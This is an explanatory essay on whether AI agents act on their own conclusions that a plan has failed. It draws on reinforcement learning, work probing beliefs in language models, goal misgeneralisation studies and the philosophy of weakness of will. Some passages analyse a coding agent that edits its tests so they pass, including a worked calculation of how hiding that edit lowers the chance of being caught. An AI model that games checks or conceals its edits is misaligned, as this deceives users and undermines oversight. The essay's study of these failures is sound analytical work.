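# Will an AI that concludes its own policy has failed keep executing it?

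## What does it mean for an AI to conclude that its policy has failed?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a robot that sorts parcels. An agent can gather plenty of evidence that its way of doing the job does not work, even say so in plain English, and then do the same thing again. People also act against their own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. When a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) reaches the right conclusion more often than it acts on it, researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

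So an agent can reach a conclusion without that conclusion governing what it does. Seeing how this happens takes a little vocabulary.

### Agents, histories and policies

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of actions the agent can take and a set of observations it can receive. A history is the sequence of both so far: first action, first observation, second action, and so on. A policy is then a function that takes in a history and gives out a probability for each possible next action:

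π : H → Δ(A)

A policy is a function from H, the set of all possible histories, to Δ(A), the set of probability distributions over the set of actions A. Given the history of a morning's debugging, the policy might return "run the tests again" with probability 0.9 and "read the error log" with probability 0.1. Abel and colleagues define an agent as this same function and see no real distinction between agent and policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also treats them as the same.

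A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each pair of action and observation. A belief is, roughly, information about the world that the agent carries and uses to choose actions. A plan is a particular course of action adopted to reach a goal, such as fixing the parser and then rerunning the tests. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) shows how plans and policies differ. A fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out whatever it observes is a "straight-line plan", which is equivalent to a policy whose actions depend only on the time and the agent's past actions. A policy in general has an entry for every history, including those in which the plan has gone wrong, so it can specify when to adopt, keep or drop a plan.

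This makes the phrase "its policy has failed" ambiguous. If the policy is the whole function, an agent that gives up on one approach and tries another is still following its policy, because the policy prescribed giving up at that point. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent, in any environment, can be described as switching among simpler agents as its history grows. In ordinary talk, "policy" often means whichever simpler agent is currently active. An agent can drop that simpler agent but not the whole function, because whatever it does is the function's output. Only an outside intervention, such as an engineer retraining the model, replaces the function.

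### What the policy reads

Suppose an agent with policy π concludes c, "this has failed", after history h. The conclusion changes the agent's behaviour only if c is added to the history that the policy takes as input and π(h, c) differs from π(h). The two outputs may not differ, because a function can give the same output for different inputs. For example, a policy that returns "continue with A" for every history still returns it when the history contains the sentence "A cannot work".

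A large neural network does a lot of computation between input and output, and a conclusion may form partway through and affect the action the network is choosing. But the network derived that conclusion from the history it had already read. At the next step it starts from the history again, and it has to derive the conclusion again unless the agent has recorded it.

Many policies use less than the full history. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Markovian policies, which depend only on the last observed state. That is enough when the state contains everything relevant, but a conclusion reached at step three is lost by step four if the state doesn't reflect it. Other agents keep a memory. In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), the agent picks its action from its memory alone, a = π(m), and then an update rule computes the new memory from the old one,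 the action and the observation. If the update rule leaves out a conclusion, that conclusion cannot affect any later action.

Language-model agents have the same structure. The model reads a context, which is all the text in front of it, and a harness, the software around the model, assembles that text and carries out the model's actions. The model's own words are among its actions, so a written verdict on approach A becomes part of the history if the harness keeps it, which it doesn't always do. Reasoning models write private "thinking" before they reply. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the interface strips the thinking of earlier turns from the conversation for older Claude models but keeps it by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward. When a conversation grows too long, a process called compaction can replace the earlier parts with a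 summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in an edition written for GPT-5.5, gives an example in which visible text carries over from step to step but the reasoning does not, and it advises developers to pass the reasoning back whenever the model uses several tools in a row.

An agent could therefore decide in its private reasoning that approach A is hopeless, leave this out of its visible reply, and resume at the user's next message from a history that shows only the work on A. If it then kept working on A, it would be because it no longer had that conclusion, not because it was stubborn.

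### Failed by what measure?

A plan or policy is a *failed means* when it no longer serves the agent's own goal as well as an available alternative, including stopping. For example, if an agent has to book a train seat and the railway's website returns the same error at every attempt while the telephone line works, trying the website again is a failed means. An agent that concludes this has a reason to change course, given its own goal.

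A *bad outcome* is a poor result, in one case, of a policy that was still the best choice in advance. A delivery robot takes the ring road, which is quicker on nineteen days in twenty, and today an accident has closed it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* defines the expected value of a policy as an average over histories,

EV(π) = Σ V(h) · Pr(h | π),

where V(h) is the value of a history and Pr(h | π) its probability under the policy. The best policy by this measure can still produce some terrible histories. The robot should take the ring road again tomorrow, though a month of closures would be good evidence that it had the probabilities wrong. (If it waits at the barrier today while a side street stands open, the waiting is a failed means.)

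The third case is *failure by another's standard*, in which the policy serves the agent's goal but not the goal its makers or users intended. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a coding agent that is told to make software pass its tests and edits the tests instead. If the agent's goal is to pass the tests, it has succeeded, though it may know that its user wanted working software. The essay proposes measuring how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

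*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues against a popular scenario in which a superintelligent machine, told to maximise human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. Loosemore argues that such a machine would know that its concepts fit the world only loosely, that its probabilities contain errors and that its searches stop early. Its programmers would point to the drip as a plain example of such an error. To go ahead anyway, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction, and that the machine would redesign itself to remove it.

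The argument has force if the plan is a failed means to the machine's goal. If that goal really is human happiness, and the drip rests on a mistaken inference about what happiness consists of, then evidence of the mistake is evidence that the plan won't achieve the goal. The argument has much less force if the goal is whatever quantity the code happens to compute. The protests may then be good evidence of what the programmers wanted but have no bearing on that quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Loosemore quotes, made roughly this reply, and added that programmers can also make mistakes in any code they write to check the machine's goals against their intentions. Loosemore answered that a machine instructed to consult its programmers would do so before rewiring their brains. That's fair, but it assumes that the checking code works, and so that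 the machine's policy already responds to the objection.

The last step of Loosemore's argument is also weaker than it looks. A machine can represent its planner as fallible and still execute the planner's output. Its behaviour would be inconsistent with its beliefs, as a person's can be, but that doesn't make such a machine impossible.

### Stated conclusions and encoded beliefs

One kind of evidence that an AI has concluded something is its stated conclusion, meaning what it writes. Another is an encoded belief, which researchers can read from the AI's internal states whether or not the AI ever states it. Researchers usually look for encoded beliefs with a probe, a small separate model that takes some of the network's internal activity as input and tries to recover what the network represents as true.

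*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate; coherent, so that "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the right of A" get the same verdict; uniform, so that one decoding method works for cities as well as for numbers; and used by the model in working out what to output. The last condition matters most here, because a probe may find information that plays no part in producing the output. Researchers can test for use by flipping the internal encoding of a statement from true to false and checking whether the model's answers get worse, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that comprehensive tests of this kind do not yet exist. So if a probe detected "approach A has failed" inside an agent that carried on with A, the reading alone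 would not show whether the agent failed to use that information or used it but something else outweighed it.

A model can internally encode an answer before its written reasoning reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each final answer from partway through the written reasoning. They used three methods: a probe of the model's internal activations, a forced answer (cutting the reasoning short and making the model choose), and a separate language model that saw only the text so far. On questions that mostly call for recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted well from the beginning, long before the separate model could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods tended to improve together. The difference between the probe's and the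 separate model's rates of improvement was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected large shifts. This gives some reason to take a written "wait, this is wrong" seriously, although the researchers got inconsistent results on whether the two happen at the same moment. They did not test how a model judges its own approach to a task, so the evidence about agents is indirect.

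Models do not always decide early and then write the reasoning afterwards. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns policies that can decline to act, probes barely beat a text-only baseline for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reached 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe applied after the model has written its explanation may only be picking up a copy of that explanation.

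Even within the visible text, a model's final reply can contradict its written reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines reasoning models under adversarial pressure and finds a class of wrong answers that arise in the step from the written reasoning to the final reply. In 84% of those cases, the correct option was still the model's most probable choice when it answered. Forcing the reply to match the reasoning did more harm than good.

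### A worked example

An agent has spent six of its ten budgeted hours on approach A. Each hour of work subtracts 3 from its score, and success adds 100. In the remaining four hours, A has a 0.1 chance of success and a different approach, B, has a 0.5 chance. Working on either would use all four hours.

| Option | Expected gain | Cost from now | Net from now | Net including the first six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
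| Continue with A | 10 | 12 | −2 | −20 |
| Switch to B | 50 | 12 | 38 | 20 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −18 |

The agent should switch. The last column subtracts the 18 already spent from every row, so the order of the options and the differences between them don't change. The 0.1 already accounts for anything the agent learned about A in the six hours and any half-finished work left over.

Without B, the agent should stop, because stopping is worth 0 and continuing with A is worth −2. This holds even if starting on A was the right decision. Suppose A seemed at the outset to have an 80% chance of success over the full ten hours, making it worth 80 − 30 = 50, and no other option looked as good. Starting on A was then a good choice, even though the first six hours produced nothing, but continuing with it is now a failed means.

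A failing approach can also be the best option left. With B gone, suppose A's chance of success is 0.2. Continuing is worth 20 − 12 = 8, so the agent should continue even though A will fail four times in five. The break-even chance is 0.12. Or suppose the chance stays at 0.1 but stopping incurs a cancellation fee of 5. Continuing is then worth −2 and stopping −5, so the agent should again continue. In either case, an agent that writes "A will probably fail" and continues with A is making no mistake. It should change course when it concludes that an available alternative is better.

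### Where the conclusion can lose its hold

Now suppose the agent correctly compares A and B at hour six, writes that B is the better bet, and then spends hour seven on A. Several faults could produce this behaviour, and fixing one may not fix another.

- The conclusion has no connection to the policy. It sat in reasoning that the harness discarded, or a summary omitted it, or it exists as an internal state that plays no part in selecting actions.
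- The connection exists but is too weak. Reading "B is better" lowers the probability of another hour on A from 0.95 to 0.8, say, and a tendency that training has built up does the rest.
- A commitment overrides the conclusion. The agent has a disposition to carry out its plan without choosing afresh at each step, and a verdict at hour six does not reopen the question. Its designers may have wanted this, for instance because they distrust verdicts reached halfway through a task.
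- The conclusion concerns a standard the agent does not hold. Suppose approach A now consists of editing the tests, which takes an hour and is sure to work. By the user's standard that hour is worth −3 and B is the better bet. By the agent's own it is worth 100 − 3 = 97. The agent can report the user's standard accurately and still edit the tests, and more evidence about what the user wanted will not move it unless its goal gives the user's wishes some weight.

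## Can an agent believe its policy has failed and still follow it?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course of action is available will continue with their present one. If he is right, an AI agent that concludes its policy has failed will drop it, and an agent that keeps following the policy never really reached that conclusion. Other philosophers think that people do act against their own judgment, and many of them think this is always irrational. But continuing can be coherent if the policy has failed only by somebody else's standard.

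### The case that it is impossible

In decision theory, the standard model of a rational agent is the expected-utility maximiser. It scores each action a by the same kind of average that scored whole policies earlier, and picks the highest:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome s if it does a, and U(s) is how much it values s. An agent working on approach A always switches to approach B once it believes B has the higher expected utility, because for this agent choosing means taking the option with the highest expected utility. A change of belief that doesn't alter which option is best doesn't change what the agent does. In the earlier example with four hours left and no approach B, the break-even chance of success was 0.12, so an agent that lowers its estimate from 0.2 to 0.13 still continues.

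This is true by definition, so we can learn little from it about the systems people build. A trained network doesn't choose by this formula unless its designers imposed it or training produced something close to it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a small system that acted against its own evaluations. It was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. One part of the system, the actor, picks the moves, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then let the player pass through the wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall,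 so an actor guided by those values would have stayed there or come back. The actor instead went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The critic's estimate can hardly be called a belief of the actor's, because the critic guides the actor's training but the actor doesn't use it when choosing a move. Still, a system can contain an unfavourable evaluation of what it is doing and carry on if nothing connects that evaluation to its choices.

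Interpretationists offer a different argument for impossibility. They hold that an agent's beliefs are whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's version, the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the predictions reliably succeed, the system has those beliefs. Some decision theorists similarly infer an agent's degrees of belief from the bets it will accept. On these views, an agent that writes "B is better" and spends the next hour on A doesn't believe what it wrote.

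The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar position through the meaning of "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare held that the function of a judgement like "I ought to do *a*" is to guide conduct. It can do so only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?", and that answer must be a command to oneself, "Let me do *a*." Anyone who sincerely assents to this command carries it out, if they can and the time is now. On this view, someone who can do *a* at that time but doesn't never judged that they ought to.

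That leaves Hare two ways to explain apparent counterexamples. The person may be psychologically unable to act otherwise, as he thought Medea was, or may be using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean only that most people would say they ought to. Similarly, a software agent may be unable to stop because its stop command doesn't work, or it may write "I should stop" as a prediction of what its user would say.

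These two explanations don't seem to cover everything. J. L. Austin described taking two segments of an ice-cream bombe at a college dinner when there was one for each guest. He gave in to temptation calmly, without snatching or losing control. He also doesn't seem to have been merely reporting other people's views about how much to take. But Hare thought it was worse to deny that judgements about what is best have a special tie to action, because then doing what one thinks worst would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another.

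The interpretationist also has to explain what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose that the agent, while spending a seventh hour on A, advises a colleague to use B, budgets for A's failure, and gives A a one-in-ten chance when asked. The hypothesis that it thinks B is better predicts all of this except its continued work on A, which is the only part the opposite hypothesis predicts. Interpretationism, at least in Dennett's version, ascribes beliefs based on the whole pattern of behaviour, so here it supports ascribing the belief that B is better and treating the work on A as the anomaly. The objection is much stronger if the agent has written "B is better" but nothing else it does depends on that sentence, because there is then little reason to call it a belief.

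We can't infer what an agent believes from its behaviour without assuming something about what it wants. A coding agent that edits the tests may want to please its user and wrongly believe this will do so, or it may know the user won't be pleased and want only for the tests to pass.

A defender of Socrates can still argue that weak-willed people change their judgement before they act. Neil Levy defends a judgement-shift account of this kind in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a roundtable of philosophers on the Brains Blog. If the account is right, they don't act against what they judge at the time. Something like this could easily happen to a language-model agent, which has to rederive any unrecorded conclusion at each step. It might judge B better at hour six, then judge A better at hour seven and work on A. But the agent may equally have kept its earlier judgement,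 so working on A doesn't prove that its judgement shifted.

### Davidson's answer: possible but irrational

Most later work on weakness of will responds to Donald Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). Davidson called the phenomenon incontinence and defined it as intentionally doing one thing while believing that an alternative is open and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

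Davidson thought it certain that such actions exist. But he also accepted two principles that seem to rule them out:

- An agent that wants to do a more than b, and believes itself free to do either, will intentionally do a if it intentionally does either.
- An agent that judges a better than b wants to do a more than b.

Together, the two principles imply that an agent never intentionally does b while judging a better and believing itself free to do a. Davidson's solution was to distinguish the conditional judgement that a is better in light of all the reasons the agent has considered from the unconditional judgement that a is better. The principles concern only the unconditional judgement, so an agent can make the conditional judgement without the unconditional one, and do b.

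An example about evidence from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the distinction clearer. Hercule Poirot concludes that everything he has seen so far points to Colonel Mustard, but he has not yet concluded that Mustard did it, and he may want more evidence before he does.

In the case of the agent at hour six, the practical reasoning would run like this:

1. In light of the half-finished code, A is better.
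2. In light of the chances of success, B is better.
3. In light of all the relevant considerations, B is better.
4. A is better.

Line 4 doesn't contradict line 3, because line 3 only states which action the reasons support. So the agent makes no logical error in moving to line 4 and working on A. It does violate what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to perform the action one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the mistake as drawing the unconditional judgement from only some of the considerations. In their example, someone eats a cake because it is delicious, leaving out their health, which they consider more important. Here the agent has based its decision on the half-finished code alone.

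Davidson's agent has a reason for what it does but no reason for doing that rather than what it judged better, so it can't fully make sense of its own action.

Sergio Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that weak-willed agents judge the option they take to be better, and that some, including Michael Bratman, allow action against an unconditional judgement. Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. A friend asks how he can possibly think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing about Sam suggests that he is still weighing the evidence. He has reached an unconditional judgement that abstaining is best, which Davidson's principles imply he can't have done if he is drinking.

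Sam's case is possible only if an agent can judge one option better without wanting it more. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a want can be out of line with the agent's own evaluation of what it wants. For instance, an agent may want a reward that seems close at hand more than it thinks the reward deserves. This is plausible for people, and it is easy to imagine a trained system wanting to pass the next test in this way. But the further an agent's wants can depart from its evaluations, the harder it is to tell weakness of will from compulsion. If an agent's wants drive it to do something that it condemns outright, it is not obvious that the agent is acting freely.

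### Broome's requirement

Davidson's principle of continence concerns action. John Broome's concerns intention, and it is more exact. Broome (2013), in *Enkrasia*, gives the rough version, that rationality requires you to intend to do what you believe you ought to do, and argues that a precise version has to be complicated. A shorter formal statement by Broome, under the name Krasia, has this structure:

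Rationality requires of N that: (B₁ and B₂) → I

- B₁: N believes that she herself ought to F.
- B₂: N believes that she herself will F exactly when she herself intends to.
- I: N intends to F.

Each part exempts some agents that the rough version would count as irrational. The word "herself" in B₁ matters because an agent may read in a log that agent 7 ought to stop without realising that it is agent 7. B₂ matters because intending something is pointless if the intention makes no difference. An agent that has launched a script it believes it cannot interrupt is not irrational for not intending to stop it.

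On this formulation, rationality requires the whole conditional "if the agent believes it ought to abandon A, it intends to abandon A." The agent can therefore comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. If the belief came from misreading an error message, giving it up is clearly the better option.

A machine's current plan is probably the nearest thing it has to an intention, so the test for violating Krasia is reasonably clear. An agent violates Krasia if it believes it ought to switch to B, believes that it will switch if it plans to, and still keeps A as its plan. If the harness keeps executing queued commands for A after the agent has changed its plan to B, the agent has not violated Krasia, even though an onlooker would see the same commands run.

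Persistence is still possible, but this account classifies one kind of it as a fault. That classification doesn't cover every kind of stubbornness. Richard Holton, for example, reserves "weakness of will" for giving up one's resolutions too easily, which is nearly the opposite failing.

### Arpaly's objection: the judgement may be the mistake

Both Davidson and Broome find fault with an agent whose judgement and action conflict. Nomy Arpaly objects that the judgement may be the faulty part. The standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but fails to do it. Huck sees this as weakness, but his action is better than the one he thinks he should take. In the reading that Jonathan Bennett made famous, Huck's judgement rests on Miss Watson's supposed property rights and ignores his affection for Jim and much else that matters.

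Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. Arpaly has another example, which doesn't depend on the novel. Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should continue. But chemistry doesn't suit her talents, and she has very good reasons to leave. If those feelings lead her to quit on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has good reason to do.

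Arpaly concludes that an agent's best judgement is "just another belief", so an action can conflict with it and still fit better with everything else the agent believes and wants. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she writes that sometimes following one's best judgement would be significantly irrational, while acting against it would be only trivially irrational.

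The same point applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent writes at hour six that A has failed, because it read the log from the wrong test run. Training has given it a tendency to persist, and over thousands of training tasks, approaches like A usually started working around hour eight. If the agent follows that tendency, it gets the better result, and its designers might be glad that its written conclusion had so little influence.

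This is a good reason not to assume that the action is wrong whenever an agent acts against its own verdict. But I don't think it removes the irrationality that Davidson and Broome had in mind. An agent that had properly taken its training experience into account would have been less sure that A had failed. This agent got the right answer even though one part of it was wrong about what it should do, and next time the error may be in the part that controls its actions.

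### The designer's purpose is not in the design

So far we have assumed that the agent judges its policy a failure by its own standard. The situation seems quite different if the standard is that of the agent's maker.

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that individual organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. Humans like the taste of sugar and fat because calories were scarce for our ancestors, and those who sought them out had more descendants. Calories are now cheap and abundant, but our tastes haven't changed. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if our tastes adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

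Yudkowsky makes the same point about tools. A Phillips screwdriver doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of driving screws was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. That purpose explains why the tool exists, but only the tool's shape affects what it does next.

Executing adaptations differs from maximising expected fitness because the two descriptions predict different responses to new information. If executing adaptations were simply how people maximise expected fitness, and modern diets had made their expectations wrong, they would lose interest in cake once they learned the facts. But people learn why they like sugar and go on liking it. They may diet, but for their health or appearance, and hardly ever to leave more descendants. Many also use contraception, knowing how sex contributes to reproduction.

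The analogy is limited because evolution, unlike an AI system's makers, has no intentions that a person could frustrate by eating cake or using a condom. The makers can also retrain the system when they notice that it isn't doing what they intended.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The main evidence that trained systems can acquire a goal their makers did not intend comes from work on CoinRun and similar games. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation. In conditions unlike those of its training, an agent keeps its capabilities but appears to pursue a different goal. They contrasted this with ordinary failure, in which the agent stops acting competently.

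In CoinRun, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned identical rewards during training. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and still ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Three further experiments used variations on the design:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
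| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys; reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys, even those it had no use for |

The reward function was correct throughout, but the CoinRun agent still did badly on the reward it had been trained on. Goal misgeneralisation therefore differs from the failure of the coding agent that edits its tests, which gets a high score on a badly chosen measure.

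Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, meaning a run of behaviour. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device following fixed rules. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the old location of its goal had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that had only memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Like Dennett's method, this one infers goals from behaviour, and the researchers admit that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

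These results date from the early 2020s and are more fragile than summaries of them suggest. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalisation by an agent that trained only with coins at the right, then kept learning in the new levels without any reward information. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

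More recent work has looked for general remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives, maximising average reward over the training environments and minimising the agent's worst expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately achieves the first objective, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy required by the theory. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments can be predicted from its training pipeline, using agents from over 100 pipelines in over 250 such environments each.

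The evidence for language models is less clear. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on human feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions over a long task. Rewarding each reasoning step helps with errors that a grader can check locally, but according to the review, nobody has shown that it detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective across a long task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists a related finding that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow domain can make it broadly misaligned.

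These experiments tell us less than one might hope about an agent that *concludes* it has failed. Nobody detected any representation of its makers' wishes in the CoinRun agent, and even its critic gave the same values whether or not a coin was visible. The agent was a feedforward network with no memory from one step to the next, and its training was over, so it could have missed a thousand coins in a row without anything changing. The experiments establish that a system can competently pursue something its makers didn't intend, but they don't show a system doing so while knowing that its makers would object.

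### Knowing what the makers wanted

Rob Bensinger argued in 2013 that such knowledge need not make the agent stop, under the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was replying to Loosemore, among others, and agreed that a clever enough machine would see what its makers meant. But he argued that the machine would use this understanding to pursue whatever goal it already had. Its makers have to give it that goal early on, when they understand their own values imperfectly and the machine may barely understand those values at all. By the time the machine is intelligent enough to spot a mistake in the goal, it uses that same goal to decide whether to correct the mistake.

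When an agent maximizes expected utility, its beliefs about its makers' wishes are part of P, the probabilities it uses to compare actions. If its utility function, U, doesn't depend on those wishes, learning about them can change what the agent does only by changing its beliefs about which actions lead to outcomes with high utility.

In the earlier coding example, editing the tests earns the agent 100, minus 3 for making the edit, while the honest approach B is worth 38. Suppose that, with probability d, the user notices in time and restores the tests, so the agent doesn't get the 100. Editing is then worth 100(1 − d) − 3, which is less than 38 when d exceeds 0.59. So the agent may behave well because it expects to be caught. But it could also lower d by hiding the edit, and understanding its user better would help it do that.

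The calculation changes if the agent's goal refers to what the user wants. Suppose the agent gets the 100 only if the user gets the software they intended, and let q be the agent's probability that edited tests would count. Editing is then worth 100q − 3, so the agent prefers B whenever q is below 0.41. If the user objects that this isn't what they meant, q falls, because the objection is evidence that the plan doesn't achieve the agent's own goal. Hiding the edit no longer helps, because a deceived user still doesn't have working software.

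Critics point out that Bensinger's argument assumes programmers write a utility function by hand. Today's language models learn from human text and then from training to follow instructions, and they mostly do what users mean without a formal definition of it. This is evidence against the idea that understanding comes first and good behaviour has to be added separately. It doesn't show that understanding guarantees good behaviour, and a model can follow users' intentions across its training tasks for more than one reason.

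*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this last difficulty precise. It considers an agent trained on labels from a human engineer, all of them correct. The agent may learn to give the correct label or to give the label that the engineer *would* give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only when the agent meets a case that would fool the engineer. An agent that learns the second policy has a goal that refers to the engineer, and it will respond to the engineer's objections. But when the engineer mistakenly approves of a failed policy, the agent can know that the approval is mistaken and still have no reason to stop.

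## When is it rational to keep a plan without reconsidering it?

An agent that judges its plan by its own goal still has to decide how often to do so. Checking takes time, and a coding agent that stopped before every edit to ask whether approach A was still its best option would make very little progress. So an agent can be right to continue a plan that has failed, because it was right not to check the plan at that point. Continuing is much harder to defend once the agent has checked and concluded that the plan has failed.

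### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman gives the best-known defence of keeping a plan without reconsidering it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which restates and refines that defence, starts by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could decide everything at the time. Bratman answers that thinking takes time, which may be short at that moment, and that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. In his example, once he has decided to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, his spouse can plan to meet him. He can also rule out the afternoon limousine to the airport, because he is seeing an old friend then.

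None of this would work if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) add that the longer an agent spends recalculating its best option, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is using.

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given what one now believes. If that is all an intention is, an agent whose relevant beliefs have changed has no reason to favour its old plan. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of reconsidering. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre, and at the door you find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or you learn that a string quartet is playing nearby. You might well change your mind if you reconsidered, but you would have to work out the alternatives and how they fit with your other plans, and the gain might not be worth the effort.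 In that case it is reasonable to see the play, even if you would reasonably have chosen the quartet when deciding from scratch.

You often can't tell whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing much of the reconsidering. Bratman therefore considers it reasonable not to reconsider when this comes from a habit that the agent can expect to serve its rational desires well enough over the long run. A good habit mostly prompts the agent to reconsider when doing so is worthwhile. It also makes the agent easier to plan around, since people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who doesn't treat every small change as a reason to cancel. If it was reasonable to adopt the plan, and it has been reasonable ever since not to reconsider it, then it is reasonable to carry it out.

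Even an agent with a good habit of keeping its plans has to reconsider at once if it comes to believe its plan is impossible. Bratman thinks the same holds when it is obvious to the agent that reconsidering is worthwhile, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement. This is his response to an objection that J. J. C. Smart had raised against rule-utilitarianism. If someone accepts a rule only for its consequences, and can plainly see that breaking it this time would have better ones, keeping it looks like "rule-worship". Much the same objection applies to an agent that stays with approach A because persistence is usually a good habit, even though it can see that it would gain 40 points by switching to B.

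Bratman conjectured that AI might differ from people in this respect. A person who reflects has to be able to justify both the habit and the particular act. A designer only has to find the architecture with the best long-run results, and that could be one in which the agent keeps going even when it can plainly see that it shouldn't. Bratman had in mind planning systems whose designers chose in advance how they would reconsider their plans. The distinction is less clear for a language-model agent, which can write out justifications for both its working rules and its next action. But the strength of a designer's best reason for building an agent to ignore its own verdicts depends on how often those verdicts are wrong, whether or not the agent can reflect.

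### Resolutions and temptation

People often have special reason to distrust their own judgement, for instance when they are trying to give up smoking. Richard Holton built his account of weakness of will around such cases. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he defines a resolution as an intention meant to defeat contrary inclinations, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those inclinations. Suppose someone resolves on Sunday to run every morning, knowing that on Monday it will seem better to stay in bed. On Monday it does, and they sincerely judge that a rest would do them good. It can still be rational for them to run, because they made the resolution for this situation.

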